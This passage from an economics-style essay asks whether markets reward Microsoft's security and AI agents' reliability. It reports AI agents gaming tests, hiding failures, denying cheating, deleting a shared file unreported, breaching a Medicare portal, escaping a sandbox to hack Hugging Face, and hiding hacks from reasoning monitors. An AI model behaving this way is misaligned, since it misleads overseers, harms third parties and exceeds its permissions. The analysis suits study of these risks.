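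Microsoft could also say that the threats had grown. Charney made this point in 2014, citing the rise of attacks by governments, and *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) describes a security environment that continues to grow more interconnected. Microsoft is an especially attractive target because so many governments use its email, so comparing it with its rivals by number of break-ins would be unfair. But the Board compared protections, and Microsoft's were weaker. The threat also wasn't new. Researchers had tracked the hackers behind the 2023 attack for more than 20 years, and Google linked them to the attacks of 2009.

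The kind of attacker may matter more than the number of attackers. Customers could hardly miss the Code Red and Nimda worms, but spies try to leave no trace. Customers are therefore less likely to detect spying, so Microsoft could neglect its defences against spies for years before they had reason to complain.

### Selling protection separately

The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of who was opening the department's mailboxes. The department had that log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium licence. The Commerce Department had a cheaper licence, so Microsoft had not kept the same records for it, and Commerce could not fully establish what the hackers had done.

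Microsoft earns a lot from selling security. It first disclosed this revenue in early 2021, and TechSpot's *Microsoft's security business made $10 billion in 2020, growing 40% YoY* puts the $10 billion at about 7% of the company's total. Channel Futures' *Microsoft Security Now $20 Billion Business with 'Tremendous Momentum'* gives $15 billion for 2022, and CIO Dive reports that revenue then passed $20 billion over twelve months, double the figure of two years earlier. This growth came in the two years after the SolarWinds attack was discovered. The attack may not have caused the growth, but it clearly didn't stop customers from buying security from Microsoft.

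A company that charges extra for protection loses money when it makes the basic product safer. Suppose keeping a detailed log costs $1 a year per user, and 100 of every 1,000 users pay $20 for a package that includes it. Giving everyone the log would cost $900 in extra storage. If 25 of the 100 then dropped the package, Microsoft would lose another $500. Providing the log for free would make financial sense for Microsoft only if it protected at least $1,400 of the company's profit, however much it helped customers.

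Microsoft profited in other ways from security problems in its own products. After the SolarWinds attack, it developed an efficient way to detect the after-effects of forged sign-ins, but offered it only as part of Sentinel, a paid add-on. When a senator asked what Microsoft had done about the weakness before the attack, Smith listed steps that customers could have taken, including buying two other Microsoft security products.

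Selling security separately has some advantages, because it pays for security research and the company risks its reputation if the protection fails. The Board also heard that few organisations studied the mailbox log closely and that smaller ones would find it difficult, so free logs alone would probably not have exposed the hackers sooner. But the State Department's alert led Microsoft to 21 other organisations that the hackers had entered. Customers who buy logs therefore also protect those who don't. They have no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to pay, so too few will buy the logs. The Board recommended that cloud companies include security logs at no extra charge, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped selling them as a premium feature.

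### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began a second security drive, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 (Microsoft (2023)). Two months later it disclosed that Russian hackers had been reading some of its most sensitive corporate email. The hackers had also gained access to some of its source code.

After the Board's report, Nadella told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. Gates had told them much the same 22 years earlier. This time Microsoft also announced, in *Security above all else* (2024), that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on security and that security would count in hiring. Later that year Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. These changes addressed the problem Warfield had described, that fixing bugs did nothing for an engineer's career.

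In June 2024, Smith told Congress that Microsoft had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the initiative. The company had added 1,600 security engineers that year and planned to add 800 more jobs the next year, according to *Microsoft in damage control mode says it will prioritize security over AI* (2024).

The attacks continued. In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. Microsoft had released a patch earlier that month, but it did not fully fix the vulnerability.

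In February 2026 Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell as Microsoft's head of security. Bell had helped lead the Secure Future Initiative, and Nadella moved him to a new job overseeing engineering quality. Gallot had run customer experience at Google's cloud business and, before that, security sales at Microsoft (Microsoft's *Investor Relations Fireside Chat Series*). In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella praised her for combining product building with value for customers and pointed to the security business's growth. That July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that the security business was consolidating its engineering teams and developing more AI security products.

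Her background suggests that Nadella wanted the security division to be run as a business that sells products. It doesn't show that Microsoft now cares less about protecting its own systems, since Bell still reports to Nadella and other executives oversee security inside each engineering team.

### Effort and results

In *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026), Geller reports that company leaders say the second drive is working. Most of the published evidence describes what Microsoft has done, not how much safer its customers are. The figures below come from Smith's testimony and *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's summary of its July progress report.

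| What Microsoft reports | Figure | What customers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on the initiative in 2024 | Equivalent of 34,000 full-time | Whether their work stopped any attacks |
| Employees' sign-ins with protection against phishing | 99.97% of user and device pairs | What an attacker could reach through the rest |
| Resources no longer open to public access | More than 732,000 | How many are still exposed |
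| Serious flaws fixed in open-source software | More than 550,000 | How many remain, and how fast new ones appear |
| Full-time staff who completed security training | More than 99% | Whether they make fewer mistakes |

Some of these measures probably make attacks harder. Rob Joyce, a member of the Review Board, also credited Microsoft with significant effort to clear out old technology (Joyce, 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But the summary omits how often hackers got in, how long they stayed before anyone noticed and how many customers lost data. Even those numbers would need careful interpretation, because a company that gets better at detecting intrusions will report more of them.

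An outside inspection would be more convincing. The Board recommended that the government check every year which protections each big cloud company uses, and publish the results. The existing federal approval process is not a good substitute. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not fully explained how one of its main cloud products protected sensitive data, and that the government approved the product even though its reviewers could not vouch for it as a result.

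Outside researchers are still finding serious flaws. In 2026 the security company Wiz found one in a central Azure database service that could have given a hacker access to the data of any customer using it. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) reports that Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same service in 2021. Microsoft fixed the new flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Wiz belongs to Google's parent company, a competitor of Microsoft, but independent experts agreed that the flaw was serious. One noted that researchers regularly find such problems in other companies' clouds.

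Microsoft also found many flaws itself once it had a better tool. In April 2026 it searched SharePoint's code with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, and found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones that month, according to a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *Renee Dudley* author page. In May a manager told engineers that they were in "a mad dash" to fix flaws as fast as the model found them. The same search might find as many flaws in other companies' old software. But Microsoft still had hundreds of serious flaws to fix in this one product more than two years into the Secure Future Initiative and nine months after the SharePoint attacks.

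## Do buyers of AI agents see and pay for reliability?

Microsoft's customers could rarely tell how secure its products were until attackers got in. Buyers of AI agents have a similar problem judging reliability, which is how consistently an agent does what its user asked without errors or unwanted side effects. Although some failures are obvious, an agent can also appear to have succeeded when it hasn't.

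### Failures that look like success

If an agent writes a program that won't run, or deletes a document its user needs that afternoon, the user finds out within hours and can try a different agent next time. Reputation should discourage such failures fairly well, because buyers can notice them by using the product.

Hidden failures often come from the way developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a trick fools the grader, training makes that trick more likely too, a problem called reward hacking.

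Suppose a shop's software should add 20% tax to a $50 item and charge $60, but a programming mistake makes it charge $50.20. An automatic test expects 60, gets 50.20 and fails. The owner asks an agent to make all the tests pass. The agent can correct the calculation, or it can edit the test to expect 50.20. Either way, the test passes and the agent reports success. If the agent edited the test, the shop still undercharges by $9.80 on each $50 item, and the test no longer detects the mistake. A programmer who read the agent's changes would notice, but people use agents partly so that they don't have to read every change.

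An agent may also harm someone other than its user. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A real user would have got the space they asked for and had no reason to complain.

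### How often agents cheat

Developers publish some figures on cheating in system cards, the safety reports that come with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests for reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's newer model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. A word like "rare" is of little use to customers when each company chooses its own tests.

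Outside tests are more useful. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Customers therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it did the work properly.

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public ranking called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. To measure reward hacking, the company runs each model through 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Some of the results below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

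| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Faisal |

These results are compatible with the British ones, because the institute found that every model it tested cheated at least once, whereas Gray Swan measured how often newer models cheated on more ordinary work. At Gray Swan's rates, a company that gave each model 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 8 hacked results a day from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Real work probably produces fewer, because Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that leave room for cheating. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined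 OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would help if a tester with no such link repeated the comparison.

The two Google models also show that a company's name can be a poor guide to its agents. A buyer who had a bad experience with Gemini 3.8 Flash might avoid Gemini 4 Neon, even though it cheated about an eighth as often. A good score for one model is also weak evidence about the company's next one.

Testers can compare the reliability of agents much faster than the safety of airlines. If one agent cheats in 2% of runs and another in 1%, the formula used for airline accidents implies that about 2,300 runs of each would be enough to detect the difference, compared with about 227 million flights for each airline. Agent reliability is therefore a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers can't judge even after use, only until someone runs the tests and publishes the results. Crashworthiness was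 similarly hard for buyers to judge before crash ratings.

But agents may behave differently at work than in a test. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum article about models gaming their tasks, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended partly on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. A customer who supervises the agent more loosely than the testers did may see more cheating than the published score suggests.

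### What agent benchmarks leave out

The best-known agent benchmarks measure how much work an agent can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

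*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept an agent's changes. This tests reliability better than automatic tests alone, because a maintainer would reject a change that only edits the test. Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Both benchmarks measure the finished work, so an agent could score well on either and still damage something outside the project, as in the shared cache case. A success rate also doesn't show what happens on the tasks an agent fails. In this example, two agents each do 80% of tasks properly, and redoing a task costs the buyer $10 when the agent says it failed.

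| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $2 | $1 |
| Does the task properly | 80% | 80% |
| Says that it failed | 20% | 2% |
| Fails but reports success | 0% | 18% |
| Total cost per task if a hidden failure costs $5 | $4.00 | $2.10 |
| Total cost per task if a hidden failure costs $100 | $4.00 | $19.20 |

Agent B is the better choice if a hidden failure costs less than about $16, and Agent A if it costs more. But a buyer who knows only the success rate and the price will choose Agent B either way.

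### What companies choose

Some of the most detailed evidence of what businesses want comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who investigated companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says companies adopt these models because of cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

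Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was "fast and cheap". A House Homeland Security Committee letter to him in April quoted the remark. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

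Companies may still value reliability. The report is a warning about dependence on China, and its main examples are companies that had already chosen Chinese models, so it can't show what most buyers prefer. Companies also wanted performance close to the best, which suggests that a cheap model that performed badly would not have sold. An error in a summary of a support call may cost Airbnb very little. Like the buyer of Agent B, it could sensibly choose the cheaper model for that job and a more reliable one where mistakes are expensive.

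Gray Swan's results don't show that these companies traded reliability for price, or that the Qwen models Airbnb uses are unreliable. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst. But InternetUA names Nvidia, an American company, alongside Z.ai and Moonshot as the makers of the weakest open models, and two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than any of them. The companies also made their choices before Gray Swan published its ranking. Even a company that tested Chinese models before buying might not have noticed a difference, because the House Homeland Security Committee warns that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

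The terms on which companies get these models matter as much as why they choose them. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Southwest could write a penalty into its contract with Boeing, but a company that downloads a free model has no seller to hold to a promise. The developer earns no margin on that company, so in Klein and Leffler's terms it has no reputation premium to lose there. However, the committees say that Chinese developers have begun to make money from their models.

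Switching seems easier for buyers of AI agents than it was for Boeing's or Microsoft's customers. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months. Despite such delays, many buyers could switch fairly quickly if they could see which agents were more reliable.

Many customers pay for closed American models when they could download a free one. They may be paying partly for reliability, but the models that cheat least in Gray Swan's tests are also among the most capable, so it is hard to tell which quality attracts buyers. Researchers could separate the two by comparing sales before and after a published reliability score changes, as Duong and Scott did with crash-test awards. Gray Swan intends its ranking partly to help businesses judge the risk of using a model,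 so the ranking could make such a study possible.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

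The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry among officials in Canberra too.

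A month after the Medicare breach, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was reward hacking, in which the agents tried to score well on the test by breaking into an outside company.

In September, OpenAI began publishing safety incidents under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers the first six, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*, says the models hid mistakes and broke rules. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six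 new safety incidents*.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If the developer can take months to notice a critical incident, its customers have little chance of noticing sooner. The 19 cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents it missed or how many tasks its agents carried out without trouble.

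There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI. The loudest complaints about the Medicare breach came from the Australian government, and *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the government's plans to respond with regulation. A weak reaction from customers would fit Jones and Rubin's explanation that markets punish companies mainly for harming their own customers or suppliers. A business that used OpenAI's agents to write code had reason to worry about how those agents might treat others, but not necessarily about the quality of its own code.

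The delay probably also softened any reaction. Customers who read in September or October about an agent's behaviour in May could hope that OpenAI had since fixed the problem, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate gives them some reason to. OpenAI's improvement would then be a commercial success even if the earlier harm never hurt its business.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

Developers can see more than their customers because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "I'll just change the test", developers can tell that it is cheating. This check fails if training teaches the model to leave such remarks out, as Google discovered by accident.

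In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that it never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). A developer who checked only the wording would have thought that the model was cheating much less.

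Suppose, for example, that the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, much less than the 61% drop in wording suggests.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning, and the wording there stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence that the penalty increased cheating is weaker, because Google's comparison covers only the wording. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google sells, and the result doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. It may just have stopped using penalised words. Google now cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

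Customers could unintentionally put similar pressure on developers. They complain about the failures they notice, so a developer that trains its agents to avoid complaints will remove visible failures first, since hidden ones don't harm the developer until someone finds them.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this kind of incentive in training. An agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let h be its chance of success if it obeys the rule, v its chance if it breaks the rule, q the chance that the monitor catches it, and F the size of the penalty, with a reward of 1 for success. Training favours breaking the rule when

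v − qF > h

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success if it obeys the rule and a 95% chance if it breaks it, and the penalty is as large as the reward. Breaking the rule then scores better on average unless the monitor catches at least 35% of violations. A seller tempted to cut safety faces a very similar condition, with the detection probability d in place of q, the share of violations the monitor catches. A better monitor raises q, but Baum argues that further training can also make an agent better at evading it, so q may fall again. This argument is theoretical, and a developer could in principle set the penalty F high enough to deter violations even when the risk of being caught is small.

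Published tests could create the same problem if developers train their agents to pass them. Some car makers strengthened only the side of the car that the insurers' small-overlap test covered. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, but an agent may still learn to recognise when someone is testing it. According to Baum, agents that can tell safety training from ordinary work can learn to follow the rules only in safety training.

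## Do AI companies compete on safety, and do they share what they learn?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the AI company whose position most resembles Volvo's. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 to focus on AI safety and on business customers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the founders wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

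### A safety brand

Anthropic has also presented itself to investors this way. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, it called its legal form consistent with its commitment to safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the public's interests as well as its shareholders'. A trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to stay in charge and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The structure lets managers give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so.

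About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products. Businesses lose money when an agent hides a mistake or deletes the wrong file, so training models not to deceive people may also make the product more useful, and the resulting sales could pay for the safety research.

Anthropic's early focus on business customers and the quality of its models are a simpler explanation for its sales than its reputation for safety, and fit the figures at least as well. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to that early focus. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth on the quality of its models. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's reputation for safety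 presumably changed little in those three months, so it can't explain the slowdown, though it could still explain why some customers chose Anthropic initially.

OpenAI and Google also talk about safety, but they mostly promise business buyers privacy and security, such as not training models on customers' data by default. Anthropic makes the same promise. Anthropic has no clear lead in reliability to advertise, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Claude in Gray Swan's tests. Published ratings similarly reduced Volvo's lead in safety.

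### What Anthropic has given up

The US government is the clearest example of a customer Anthropic has lost over safety. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

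Those limits mostly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers. This choice was much more expensive than Volvo's speed limit. It is good evidence that the company will sometimes put its principles ahead of a sale, but poor evidence that safety sells.

TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

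In November the company took new steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which it said freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

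Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment that it may extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes it might, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while 60- to 90-day waits would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

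Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. A single day's movement is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory is that one careful company can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this works. Rivals can copy the safety techniques a company publishes, responsible practices attract talented staff and so push other companies to match them, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

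His main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers only "sometimes" have a similar effect.

This makes the theory more plausible, because AI researchers can judge a company's safety practices much better than its customers can. If a practice costs $50 million a year, and 200 researchers would each want an extra $300,000 a year to work somewhere without it, dropping it would save $50 million but add $60 million in pay. The incentive would remain even after every company adopted the practice, since any company that dropped it would have to pay its researchers more. But the incentive applies only to practices that researchers know and care about, and researchers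 who own shares also profit from faster releases.

The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best case for the theory. These documents set out how a company will test for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were also pressing companies for such plans at the time, so imitation explains only part of the spread. By June 2026, California and New York law required these frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

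A company can easily copy a document, but copying a delay means giving up sales or a lead. Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He sees another problem with his own strategy: it works best for the leading company, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. Häggström's objection also applies here, because rivals have little to match if the most safety-minded company will wait only 14 days by itself.

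### Sharing threats

Airlines don't compete on safety, but they do pool what they learn. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which its director, Meserole (2026), described to Congress as a non-profit supported by the industry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are its members. In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

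- Flaws that outsiders could exploit, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Attempts to steal or tamper with models.
- Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If one company shares a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the others can try it on their own models and block it before criminals use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, much as airlines may not use pooled data for advertising.

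The agreement is limited in both membership and scope. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.7 did badly in Gray Swan's tests, and the Chinese developers are not members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that quietly edits a test to make it pass, although customers are much more likely to encounter that problem than a bioweapon.

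The companies also have a commercial reason to share some information. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the outputs. Such copying threatens their sales as well as safety.

### Testing each other's models

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Airlines don't test each other this way. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more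 often and made more mistakes.

Competitors have a reason to look for flaws in each other's models, and these results were not all favorable to the company running the tests. But both companies had to agree to take part, and the models were already on sale. A car maker, by contrast, can't block a crash test, because the testers can buy its cars from a dealer.

### Reporting incidents

OpenAI voluntarily published incidents involving its agents, sometimes months late, but the law now requires some reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly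 covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes and deception that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the Medicare breach, whose direct effects were minor, may well have fallen outside it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cites aviation as a model for AI. The AI industry's arrangements for sharing information are still very different from aviation's.

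| | American airlines | Frontier Model Forum | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every airline | Six companies | Large frontier developers |
| Identity protection | MITRE removes identifying details, and rules limit punishment | Confidential exchange, on terms that are mostly secret | Reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| Trusted third party | MITRE, which neither regulates airlines nor competes with them | The Forum, which the industry supports | A state agency |
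| Obligation to act | Voluntary remedies, but the FAA can order changes | None made public | Companies must report, but the reporting rule does not require a fix |
| Measured results | Alarm rates before and after a remedy | "Concrete" improvements, with no figures | Annual summaries start in 2027 |

*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. A bigger weakness is that the Forum has not published figures, such as the rate of successful jailbreaks before and after members shared a defence.

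The Forum argues that sharing a concern with other companies should not automatically trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. Aviation's protected reports support this. But airlines also pool flight-recorder data, which shows problems that nobody chose to report. AI companies could keep similar routine records of their agents' work, yet none of the Forum's three categories covers them, so the companies choose which warning signs their rivals see.

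### Asking for rules

On 30 November 2026, within hours of each other, the leading companies asked for limits on their own industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what each wanted. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies and the 60- to 90-day wait, and would let the government block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was no way forward without regulation.

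A company that expected customers to reward it for waiting would not need a law to make its rivals wait. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company that delayed alone would bear the whole cost of a benefit shared by the public. Amodei's five principles concern severe dangers, and none covers whether an agent does ordinary office work properly, which is consistent with companies expecting customers to reward ordinary reliability.

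David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that big companies could easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, which would ruin small ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

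Secret rules can create the same advantage. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing models mainly to large companies, leaving out most open-source developers. People who want strict rules also raise the objection. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

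Sacks's argument is strongest against audits and paperwork that would apply to every developer, and weaker against the waiting period. If the law copied Anthropic's own promise, it would cover only models that advance the frontier, so the leaders would have to wait while smaller rivals caught up. Even if Anthropic would gain from a particular rule, its motives don't determine whether the rule would make people safer. The 1982 packaging rule, for example, helped Tylenol but also protected other brands' customers.

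Anthropic's earlier proposal for a federal law shows what the company thinks voluntary sharing lacks. The Decoder reports that the law would require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days, publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also set up a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

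While Congress considers such rules, the companies are building their own. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that Hassabis proposed, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. That authority answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI body would have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027.
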